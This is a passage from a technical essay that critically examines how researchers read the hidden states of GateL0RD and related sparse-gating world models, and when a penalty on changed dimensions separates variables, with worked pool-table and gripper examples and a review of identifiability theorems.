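These rates look excellent, but onsets are rare. The following arithmetic is not in the paper. A 50-step run with one onset has 49 other steps, and at a rate of 8.9%, gates open at about 4.4 of them:

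$$\frac{0.978}{0.978 + 49 \times 0.089} \approx 0.18$$

In runs that contain an onset, therefore, under a fifth of the steps with an open gate mark it. Only half of the runs contain one, so the share over the whole set is about a tenth. Someone who took every gate opening as a sign that the agent had just gained control would usually be wrong.

Some of the false alarms may be harmless. A gate at 0.46 moves a dimension a little less than halfway to its new value, so the network may need several steps to finish recording the onset, and only one of those steps can count as a hit. An opening one step too early counts as both a miss and a false alarm. The two rates don't show whether the extra openings cluster around the onset or how much the state changes at each one.

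The example without control has fewer gate openings than the average rate would suggest. If gates opened independently at 8.9% of steps, only about 1% of 50-step runs would have no openings ($0.911^{50} \approx 0.009$). Either the extra openings are concentrated in certain runs or networks, or the example is unusual.

The rates also combine all eight gates, so they do not show whether the same dimension changes at every onset. A reader would need to know this before labeling a dimension "control". Separate hit and false-alarm rates for each dimension would show it. One could calculate the same rates for the GRU and the LSTM by setting a threshold for their changes, and the comparison would no longer depend on plots.

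Gumbsch and colleagues did not edit the state to test whether the network uses the control dimension, but GateL0RD's design provides partial evidence, because its output depends only on the current input and the state. Suppose the agent makes the same move from the same place before and after it visits the computer, and the predicted robot moves only the second time. If only one dimension of the state has changed in between, that dimension must be responsible, unless the input reveals that the agent controls the robot. For example, the initial state may contain the robot's starting position, and the network could then infer control from an input that shows the robot somewhere else. To exclude this, one could set the dimension to its later value at the beginning of a run and check whether the predicted robot moves with the agent.

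The argument also relies on prediction errors. The table compares these errors between runs in which the agent's actions grow steadily larger, as they did in training, and runs in which the action sizes are random. The last column is the ratio of the two errors.

| Network | Growing actions, as in training | Random action sizes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GateL0RD | 0.00015 | 0.0011 | 7-fold |
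| LSTM | 0.00018 | 0.0173 | 96-fold |
| GRU | 0.00030 | 0.0118 | 39-fold |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.00064 | 0.0062 | 10-fold |

GateL0RD and the LSTM have similar errors on familiar data. On the shifted data, GateL0RD's error is about a tenth of the GRU's and a sixteenth of the LSTM's. Actions in the shifted data are about twice as large on average, so any network's error would probably rise somewhat.

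Gumbsch and colleagues also chose new learning rates for the other networks to suit the shifted data. This helped the GRU and the LSTM, but GateL0RD still had the lowest error. When all the networks were trained on random action sizes from the start, the GRU and the LSTM did about as well as GateL0RD. They can therefore learn the task, and their higher error on the shifted data comes from the pattern in the training data.

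According to Gumbsch and colleagues, GateL0RD copes better because its state contains mostly unobserved information, while the other networks also store information such as past actions and so come to depend on how these usually develop. The flat plots support the first half of this explanation, since a constant state can't follow a moving agent. The simple recurrent network is evidence against the second half, because it has no gates and sends all its input through its state, yet its error on the shifted data is about half the GRU's. Fitting a probe for the time step or the action size to each network's state would test the explanation directly.

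They also used the networks to plan. A search procedure used the network's predictions to test many action sequences, looking for one that would bring the robot to a goal. A good plan has to send the agent to the computer first, although this doesn't affect the robot until the agent arrives. GateL0RD had the highest success rate.

### A sheep behind a wall

The Shepherd task requires the network to remember an exact number, which is harder to keep in a leaking state than a control flag with only two values. A sheep walks straight down from the top of the scene at a constant speed and disappears behind a wall. When the agent pulls a lever, a gate opens and the sheep comes out at the same horizontal position. To catch it, the agent has to put a cage in the right place beforehand, so the network must remember the sheep's horizontal position for more than 30 steps.

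GateL0RD, with λ = 0.0001, was the only network that reliably learned to predict where the sheep would reappear. The LSTM improved much later and less reliably, and the GRU hardly improved at all. When used for planning, only GateL0RD caught the sheep more than half the time on average.

This is good evidence that GateL0RD can preserve a value, but it does not show where the value is stored. The sheep is visible at the beginning and its horizontal position never changes, so the network that sets the initial state could write that position in once, and no gate would have to open for it. A plot of changes would then show the most important number in the state as a flat line at zero. A probe for the horizontal position, fitted just before the gate opens, would find the value.

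Gumbsch and colleagues also replaced the LSTM with GateL0RD in an agent that learned small grid-world games by trial and error, such as fetching a key to open a door. With λ at 0.01, the GateL0RD agent matched or exceeded the LSTM agent's success rate in every game and usually learned faster. They think this is because GateL0RD learns more quickly to store facts such as whether the agent has picked up a key. The learning curves fit this explanation, but they can't show that any dimension of the hidden state represents the key.

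### Grasping a box

The most complex of the prediction tasks is Fetch Pick and Place, in which a simulated robot arm moves a box with a two-fingered gripper. Gumbsch and colleagues gave the networks only 11 of the 25 numbers in the full simulator state and left out all the velocities and the box's rotation.

To read the state, Gumbsch and colleagues selected 25-step sequences in which the hand first touches the box at step 5, grasps it and lifts it. They trained GateL0RD on 3,200 such sequences with 16 dimensions and λ at 0.0001. Depending on the training run, one or three dimensions changed around the time the network predicted the grasp. The state then stayed constant while the box was in transit. They take this as a hint that one dimension encodes "transporting an object". In the network that changed three dimensions, however, it is unclear whether each one has its own meaning.

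The fixed timing makes the label less certain. In training, the grasp always came at step 5, so a dimension that changes at step 5 could be following either the hand or the usual course of a run. If the hand instead arrives at step 8, a dimension that follows it should change three steps later. Gumbsch and colleagues had 3,200 runs with grasps between steps 6 and 10, but they used them to measure prediction errors, not hit rates. All the networks predicted these runs much worse than the familiar ones. GateL0RD's accuracy fell least, although the LSTM had been slightly better on the familiar runs. GateL0RD therefore probably relies less on the usual timing than the other networks do, but it still relies on it to some extent.

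Whether the grasp is an unobserved variable is also debatable. The input includes the position of the box relative to the gripper and the positions of the fingers, so a probe on the current input alone might detect quite accurately whether the hand is holding the box. GateL0RD is penalized for every change to its hidden state, so one would expect it to store something that the input doesn't already show. The change at the grasp may therefore record how fast the box moves, or help the network when its own predicted positions are slightly wrong. The plots can't distinguish between these explanations, because each would produce a change at the same time.

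In a further experiment, Gumbsch and colleagues trained the networks on 12,800 runs of 50 steps in which the robot pushed, slid or flicked the box as well as lifting it. All the networks predicted about equally well, but GateL0RD with λ at 0.001 was slightly worse than the others and GateL0RD without the penalty was slightly better. The researchers attribute the difference to the gripper's velocity. A controller inside the simulator adjusts the gripper many times between two time steps, so its velocity changes continuously, and a network has to update its state continuously to track it. With variables like this, a larger λ makes the state easier to read but the predictions less accurate.

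### Reaching, grasping and transporting

The 2022 study of event boundaries by Gumbsch and colleagues used the same robot arm with more controlled movements, scripted as three kinds of 25-step run. In the first, the hand reaches for the box, grasps it, carries it to a goal and holds it there. In the second, the hand only points by moving to the goal. In the third, the arm stretches by repeating a single random command. The state again had 16 dimensions, but the network had to predict the robot's next action as well as the next observation.

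With λ at 1, the network predicted as accurately as a version with a GRU and updated its state only a few times per run. This λ is not comparable with the earlier values, because the study scored predictions by their log probability instead of by squared error. In the grasping example, the state changed when the hand reached the box, when the fingers had closed around it, and when the hand arrived at the goal. The four periods of constant state correspond to reaching, grasping, transporting and holding. Stretching produced no clear change.

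The dimension that changed when the hand reached the box also changed in the pointing runs, when the hand reached the goal without touching any box. Someone who had plotted only the grasping runs might have mislabeled it "contact with the box". A label such as "the hand has arrived at its target" fits both events. Gumbsch and colleagues interpret the shared dimension as a sign that the two events are similar.

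Because the network must predict actions, its state may record what the robot is about to do, in addition to or instead of the physical situation. In a scripted run, the hand's next action depends on the current part of the script, and each of the changes comes where one part ends and the next begins. Distinguishing these possibilities would require runs in which the box slips out of the gripper while the script continues, or in which the script changes while the box stays in the hand.

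The state plots come from one example network, but the study also has evidence from all ten training runs. After two steps of a new run, a second network predicted what the robot would observe the next time a gate opened. All ten networks predicted that the hand would be close to the box in the grasping example and at the goal in the pointing example. If gates had opened at arbitrary moments, the predicted positions would have been scattered along the path or fallen somewhere in the middle, as they did for stretching. This supports the claim that the boundaries are consistent better than the plots do, but it does not show that the networks use similar dimensions to mark them.

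Gumbsch and colleagues repeated the training on more varied and noisier movements, similar to those in the earlier study. With λ at 5, an example run showed two strong changes, one at the grasp and one on arrival at the goal. The change for reaching the box no longer stood out. The network predicted observations better than the GRU version did, but it predicted actions worse.

They also used the boundaries to model how infants watch a hand reach for a toy. The model could look at the hand, the box or the goal, and it chose the view that minimized uncertainty about both the next step and the next boundary. With training, it began to look at the box before the hand reached it. Infants show a similar shift between 6 and 11 months. The match is qualitative and concerns where the model looks, so it adds little to what we know about the hidden state.

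### Keys, doors and boulders in a model that learns from images

In the first two studies, the networks whose states Gumbsch and colleagues plotted received neat lists of coordinates. Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, put a GateL0RD cell into an agent that learns from pixels. They call the method THICK. Like Variational Sparse Gating, it builds on DreamerV2, but it keeps the GRU and adds a small sparse part beside it:

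$$\begin{aligned}
c_t &= \text{GateL0RD}(a_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, c_{t-1}) && \text{context, 16 dimensions}\\
h_t &= \text{GRU}(a_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, c_t, h_{t-1}) && \text{ordinary state, 256 dimensions}
\end{aligned}$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action and $z$ is a code for the current image. Without another change to the design, the network could avoid the penalty by keeping everything in $h$ and never updating the context. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore make it predict everything twice, once with $h$ and once without. The predictions without $h$ can use only the context as longer-term memory, so the context has to contain something useful. A second, higher-level model then learns to predict the situation just before the next context change, skipping the steps in between.

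In example runs, the context changed at these moments:

| Task | Context changes when |
|---|---|
| Key and locked door (a dungeon game) | the agent finds the key, picks it up, opens the door, or leaves |
| Boulders and a river (a dungeon game) | the agent pushes a boulder into the water |
| Numbered pads | the agent steps on a pad |
| Robot arm and door | the arm grabs the handle |
| Robot arm and puck | the arm moves the puck |

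These events differ in how much they require memory. An agent that has picked up a key needs to remember it, because the image of the room may not show it. When the agent steps on a pad, the image already shows where it is standing. In the robot tasks, the context also changed at the edges of the workspace. All of these changes seem to occur when the rules for predicting the next images change. This can happen without a change in an unobserved variable, so a reader can't tell from a context change alone which kind of event has occurred.

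For four of the dungeon tasks, Gumbsch and colleagues measured how often the context changed within one step of moments they considered crucial. They used ten runs for each of seven trained agents.

| Task | Crucial moment | Context changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ring that lets the agent cross water | just before picking up an item | 97.1% |
| Key and locked door | just before picking up an item | 91.4% |
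| Wand that kills a monster | just before picking up an item | 91.4% |
| Escape in five stages | in front of a boulder that blocks the way | 88.6% |

The percentages are hit rates, and they are hard to judge without a false-alarm rate because a three-step window can easily contain a context change by chance. If the context changed at random at 20% of all steps, about 49% of such windows would contain a change ($1 - 0.8^3$). At 50% of all steps, the figure would be 88%. Gumbsch and colleagues plot the overall rate of context changes during training, which differs between tasks, but do not compare it with these results. Applying the same three-step window to randomly chosen moments of the same runs would provide the missing comparison.

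Another reason for caution is how they chose the weight of the sparsity penalty. They compared several values on two tasks from each group and selected one based on the agent's performance and an inspection of the higher-level predictions. For new tasks, they recommend looking for a value that produces few context changes, but not too few. This is a sensible way to build an agent, but it means the examples come from settings they had already found to give meaningful boundaries.

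The ordinary state complicates any reading of the context because it has 256 dimensions, can change at every step, and could also store the key. A researcher who edited the context might see no effect on the detailed predictions, because the GRU could supply the same information. It would be better to test such an edit on predictions made without $h$.

The higher-level model's small set of codes for what might happen next poses a similar difficulty. In the five-stage task, the model had three codes. Near the start of the example run, one code predicted that the agent would pick up the ring, but near the end it predicted that the agent would leave the room. Another stood for pushing the boulder at some steps and for stepping up to the door at a later one. A code's meaning depends on the situation, so a fixed label would be wrong for part of the run.

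The boundaries help the agent learn. In the dungeon games, THICK matched or outperformed DreamerV2. In a corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other, its advantage tended to grow with the corridor's length, until neither agent found the reward. A model that jumps over many steps can pass information about a distant reward back to the start more quickly. The boundaries can provide this benefit without having a meaning that people recognize, so the scores are not evidence that the labels are correct.

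Gumbsch, Butz and Martius co-wrote all three studies, and no independent group seems to have repeated the readings so far. *THICK in JAX*, by Daniš and Gumbsch, provides a newer version of the code, built on DreamerV3 and with a setup for playing Pokémon, but it comes from the same circle of researchers and does not test what the context stores. An outside group could check the simpler results without much effort, because the original code is public and training GateL0RD on Robot Remote Control took three to four hours on ordinary processors. The group could then calculate the rates for each dimension and try the edit that hands the agent control from the start.

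## When sparse change separates variables, and when it does not

GateL0RD's plots are weak evidence that a penalty on how many dimensions change leads the network to store the pool ball's x- and y-velocity in separate dimensions. The penalty doesn't refer to any particular variable, so whether it favors separate dimensions depends on which variables change at the same time. For a pool ball, that depends on the shape of the table.

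### Bounces on a rectangular table

The pool table and gripper calculations in this section, which are not from the papers on GateL0RD, compare the penalties of different *codes*. A code is a fixed rule that turns the ball's velocity into state dimensions. Suppose the cushions run parallel to the coordinate axes, there is no friction, and the network records every bounce.

If the dimensions hold $v_x$ and $v_y$, each bounce changes one of them and adds λ to the loss. In the rotated code, which holds $v_x + v_y$ and $v_x - v_y$, each bounce changes both and adds 2λ.

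No linear code changes fewer dimensions per bounce than one that stores one velocity component in each dimension. Suppose the state is $h = Mv$, where $M$ is an invertible 2 × 2 matrix. A bounce off a side wall changes the velocity by $(-2v_x, 0)$, so it changes the state by $-2v_x$ times the first column of $M$. The number of dimensions that change is therefore the number of nonzero entries in that column, or in the second column for an end wall. An invertible matrix has no column of zeros, so every bounce changes at least one dimension and adds at least λ. A code reaches this minimum at both kinds of wall only if each column has exactly one nonzero entry. Because $M$ is invertible, the two entries are in different rows, so each dimension holds one velocity component, apart from scale and sign.

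The advantage shrinks if the penalty depends on the size of each change. When a bounce turns a velocity of 2 into −2, one dimension of the separate code changes by 4. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, two dimensions each change by 2.83 instead.

| Penalty on a change of size Δ | Separate code | Rotated code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for any change (L0) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Square root of Δ | 2 | 3.36 | 1.68 |
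| Δ (L1) | 4 | 5.66 | 1.41 |
| Δ² (L2) | 16 | 16 | 1 |

### Tables of other shapes

Now turn the table by 45 degrees while the network still receives x- and y-positions. A cushion that faces in the direction $n$, a vector of length 1, reverses the part of the velocity along $n$:

$$v' = v - 2(v \cdot n)\,n$$

For $n = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, the velocity (2, 1) becomes (−1, −2). Both components change, but $v_x + v_y$ goes from 3 to −3 while $v_x - v_y$ stays at 1. A code that stores the sum and the difference therefore changes in one variable instead of two. A researcher who looked only for $v_x$ and $v_y$ would conclude that the network mixes the two velocities, although its dimensions match the orientation of the cushions exactly.

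On a triangular table, each dimension of a linear code can stay constant at only one of the three walls. If the ball hits all three equally often, the best code changes 4/3 dimensions per bounce on average, compared with 2 for a code in which no dimension stays constant at any wall. Three codes tie for best, so training runs could easily end up with different ones.

A round post can deflect the ball in any direction, so both components of its velocity usually change. Suppose a share $q$ of the bounces are off posts and the rest are off cushions parallel to the axes. The average penalty per bounce is then $(1+q)\lambda$ for the separate code and $2\lambda$ for the rotated code. When $q$ is 0.8, the separate code's penalty is only 10% lower, and the rotated code could offset that by fitting the training data slightly better.

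Statistical independence between the two velocities does not help separate them. If someone occasionally strikes the ball, giving it a random new velocity, the components may be independent, but they change together, so the penalty is the same for both codes. By contrast, the effect that Dorrell and colleagues studied in networks with nonnegative units depends on which combinations of values occur, not on when the values change.

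### Other codes with one change per bounce

If both velocities are packed into one number, such as $10v_x + v_y$, only one dimension changes per bounce, so on the rectangular table the penalty is the same as for separate dimensions. At a round post, the penalty is λ for the packed number and 2λ for separate dimensions. Posts therefore weaken the case for separate dimensions over rotated ones and strengthen the case for packing.

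GateL0RD's output networks probably prevent this kind of packing. As the packed number runs from 0 to 99, $v_y$ repeatedly climbs from 0 to 9 and drops back, which is hard to reproduce with a single layer. Two yes-or-no facts $a$ and $b$ are much easier to pack, because $2a + b$ takes only the values 0 to 3 and three threshold units can recover $b$.

The network could also encode speed and direction. A bounce without energy loss changes the ball's direction but not its speed, so this code adds only λ per bounce on a table of any shape, with or without posts. The count is therefore never lower for x- and y-velocity than for speed and direction. But x- and y-velocity may suit the prediction task better, because the network has to output the changes in x and y. It can read these almost directly from $v_x$ and $v_y$, but would have to compute a sine and a cosine to get them from speed and direction.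 If GateL0RD does separate the two components, the form of its output is probably part of the reason.

### Variables that change together

"The gripper is closed on the object" and "the object moves with the hand" normally become true and false together. Encoding them in two dimensions would add 2λ to the loss at each grasp, while one shared dimension adds λ and predicts equally well. The penalty therefore favors merging them, and we can't tell from such runs which fact the shared dimension represents.

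Rare exceptions may not be enough to separate two variables. Suppose the object slips out of the closed gripper once in 100 grasps. A second dimension adds a penalty of λ at each grasp and each release, or about 200λ in total. With λ at 0.0001, as in the grasping experiment, the total is 0.02. The second dimension lowers the overall loss only if it reduces the prediction error during that one slip by more than 0.02.

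### Variables that never stop changing

Friction changes both velocity components at every step, so a network that tracks it would make 100 changes over a 50-step run. With λ at 0.01, these would add 1.0 to the loss whether the code is separate or rotated, and bounces would no longer give the separate code an advantage. A speed-and-direction code would need only 50 changes for the slowing, one per step, plus one for each bounce. The penalty on changes therefore favors speed and direction when the network tracks friction.

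The network can also ignore the slowing, as GateL0RD seems to do, or hold a value for ten steps and then correct it in one jump. On a plot, that jump would look like an event, although nothing abrupt happened to the ball. Gumbsch and colleagues call their penalty "counterproductive" for systems whose unobserved variables change continuously.

### What the theorems assume

A set of variables is *identifiable* if every model that fits the data perfectly must contain the same variables, apart from harmless differences such as order and sign. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a well-known negative result. For any two or more independent variables $z$ with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions $f$ mix every variable into every other and leave the overall distribution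 unchanged. A model built on $f(z)$ can produce the same observations as a model built on $z$, so no method can determine from the observations alone which model is right.

For two standard normal variables, $f$ can be a 45-degree rotation. For two uniform variables, $f$ can convert each into a normal variable, rotate the pair, and convert back. The theorem still allows separation in practice, but it shows that independence isn't enough and that both the data and the model need further structure. Bounces that change one component at a time are an example, because a rotation does not preserve this property.

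Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 image models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify the models that had separated the variables well without using labels. Their models were not recurrent, but the same difficulty arises with GateL0RD, since a researcher who chooses λ because the plot looks readable is informally using labels.

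Sparse change over time can provide the missing structure. Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, assumed that an image is a function $x_t = g(z_t)$ of several variables and that each variable changes independently, with probability density

$$p(z_{t,i} \mid z_{t-1,i}) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-r\,|z_{t,i} - z_{t-1,i}|^{\alpha}\big), \qquad \alpha < 2.$$

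The constant $r$ sets the typical size of a change. When $\alpha$ is small, most changes are tiny, with occasional large jumps. If different values of $z$ always give different images, a model with the right $r$ and $\alpha$ that matches the distribution of neighboring image pairs provably recovers the variables up to order and sign.

The reason is the same as on the pool table. If real objects mostly move either horizontally or vertically, a rotated code turns these moves into diagonal ones, which are less likely under the assumed distribution. At $\alpha = 2$ the exponent is a sum of squares, which a rotation doesn't change, so the proof fails. In the paper's experiments, a version with $\alpha = 2$ performed much worse.

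To check whether real changes are sparse, Klindt and colleagues measured over 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in videos and found that an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 fitted best. They then trained an image model with $\alpha$ at 1 and scored it by pairing each variable with one dimension and averaging the pairs' absolute correlations. On outlines of pedestrians with a longer gap between frames, it scored 79.6%, compared with 67.6% and 58.5% for two earlier methods. On simple shapes that moved like objects in real videos, it scored 49.1%, no better than the earlier methods. Sparse change therefore does not guarantee separation when the theorem's other assumptions fail.

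*Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2021) relies on a different kind of sparsity, in which every variable may change at every step but each depends on only a few others. In the paper's example, a tree never moves, a robot can bump into the tree, and a ball can bounce off both. The method penalizes the number of arrows in a graph of which variables affect which. If the model fits perfectly, has no more arrows than the real system, and meets some technical conditions, it recovers the separate variables.

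One condition is that the arrows single out each variable. The robot's next position depends on the tree and the robot, and the robot's position affects the robot and the ball. Only the robot is in both lists, so the arrows single it out. The pool ball would fail this test even if each observation showed its velocity. Its next x-position depends on its x-position and x-velocity, and so does its next x-velocity, because the ball turns around when it reaches a wall. The arrows separate motion along x from motion along y, but not position from velocity.

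In simulations with ten variables, the right penalty on arrows improved separation. A linear probe could recover the variables well from the codes that most competing methods produced, but the individual dimensions of those codes did not match the variables. When Lachapelle and colleagues violated some of the assumptions, the penalty still helped in all but one dataset, though less.

*Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) extends the theory to predict which variables will stay mixed. It leaves cases where objects affect each other only in particular situations to future work. The pool table is such a case, since the wall affects the ball only when the ball bounces off it.

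Neither Klindt's nor Lachapelle's theorem covers a trained GateL0RD network on the pool table, as a comparison of their assumptions shows.

| Assumption | Theorem | GateL0RD on the pool table |
|---|---|---|
| A single observation determines every variable | Both | No, the input lacks the velocity |
| Each variable changes independently of the others | Klindt | No, the position determines when the velocity changes |
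| Changes are mostly small, with occasional jumps | Klindt | Roughly |
| The next value of each variable is partly random | Both | No, the physics is deterministic |
| The model matches the data distribution exactly | Both | At best approximately |
| The model has no unnecessary arrows | Lachapelle | The penalty counts changes, and any dimension can affect any gate |

The missing velocity is the most serious problem. Away from the walls, two consecutive positions are enough to calculate the velocity, so a pair of positions could be treated as a single observation. This does not work for the sheep that disappears behind a wall for more than 30 steps.

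Some recent theorems do use several observations. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) recovers variables arranged in $L$ layers as a group from $2L+1$ neighboring observations (three for one layer), even with noise. Separating the variables within the group requires further assumptions about sparsity. *Online Time Series Forecasting with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) uses past observations and assumes that the unobserved variables affect the observations only sparsely. It also allows one observation to affect the next directly, as the ball's position does.

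*Causal Representation Learning with Instantaneous and Lagged Relations via Nonstationarity* (2026) still estimates the variables from the current observation alone. *Where Latents Belong and How They Flow* (2026) only distinguishes variables by whether they receive information from the past, pass it on, or do neither, without recovering every arrow in the causal graph. These theorems concern models of how data arise, so they do not show that training a recurrent network with a penalty on changed dimensions will separate its variables.

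### Test runs that separate the candidates

A researcher who controls the simulator can make variables change at different times. In *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions*, Bing, Ninad and colleagues (2023) worked out how much variety is enough for a related problem, in which an experimenter fixes some variables at constant values in each environment and lets the rest vary. If two of three variables are fixed, only one still varies, but all three dimensions of a mixed code can vary. Bing and colleagues proved that, for linear mixtures, the code with the fewest varying dimensions recovers the original variables if no variable is always fixed together with another.

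Fixing several variables at once can reduce the number of environments needed for $d$ variables from $d$ to $2\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$, according to one analysis. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) also finds that the required number grows only with $\log d$, even when the experimenter doesn't know which variables each intervention affects. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) reports that BISCUIT, a method for interactive videos, similarly requires that an agent not always affect the same two variables together.

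The same principle works for test runs. Eight candidate variables can be numbered from 0 to 7 in three-digit binary. Each digit gets two runs, one in which only the variables with a 1 in that position change and one in which only those with a 0 change. Every variable then changes in exactly three of the six runs, and no two variables share the same three. A dimension that changes in four or more runs is responding to more than one variable, whether it holds a sum or a packed number.

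*Causal Curiosity* (2020) describes an agent that chooses its own experiments one factor at a time. Once it can sort environments by gravity, it compares environments with the same gravity to learn about friction. Each additional factor doubles the number of groups, so the method scales poorly to many factors.

For the pool ball, three kinds of event are enough to distinguish the codes. The table shows which dimensions would usually change.

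| Code | Side wall | End wall | Rough patch that halves the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_x$ and $v_y$ | first | second | both |
| $v_x + v_y$ and $v_x - v_y$ | both | both | both |
| Speed and direction | second | second | first |
| One packed number | first | first | first |

The shots should avoid the corners, where the ball hits two walls almost at once. They should also start from many points and at many speeds, so that the ball does not always hit a side wall at the same step or always hit a side wall before an end wall.

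The runs for the gripper have to be more artificial. In a simulator, we can bolt the box to the table, so that the fingers close on it but it does not move with the hand, or we can attach the box to the open hand. The next table shows when a dimension would change, depending on what it stands for.

| Test run | Fingers closed on the box | Box moves with the hand | Both are true | Step 5 has come |
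|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grasp at step 5 | step 5 | step 5 | step 5 | step 5 |
| Ordinary grasp at step 12 | step 12 | step 12 | step 12 | step 5 |
| Fingers close on a bolted box at step 12 | step 12 | no change | no change | step 5 |
| Box attached to the open hand at step 12 | no change | step 12 | no change | step 5 |

A bolted box is a better test than an empty gripper because the fingers stop at the same width as in a real grasp, so the network can't distinguish the two cases from the fingers alone.

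The training data contained no bolted or attached boxes, so the network's response to them may be erratic, and one run of each kind would prove little. Even a consistent response shows only how a dimension trained on ordinary grasps behaves in a new situation. To find out whether the network would separate the two facts if training favored it, the researcher has to include such boxes in the training data.
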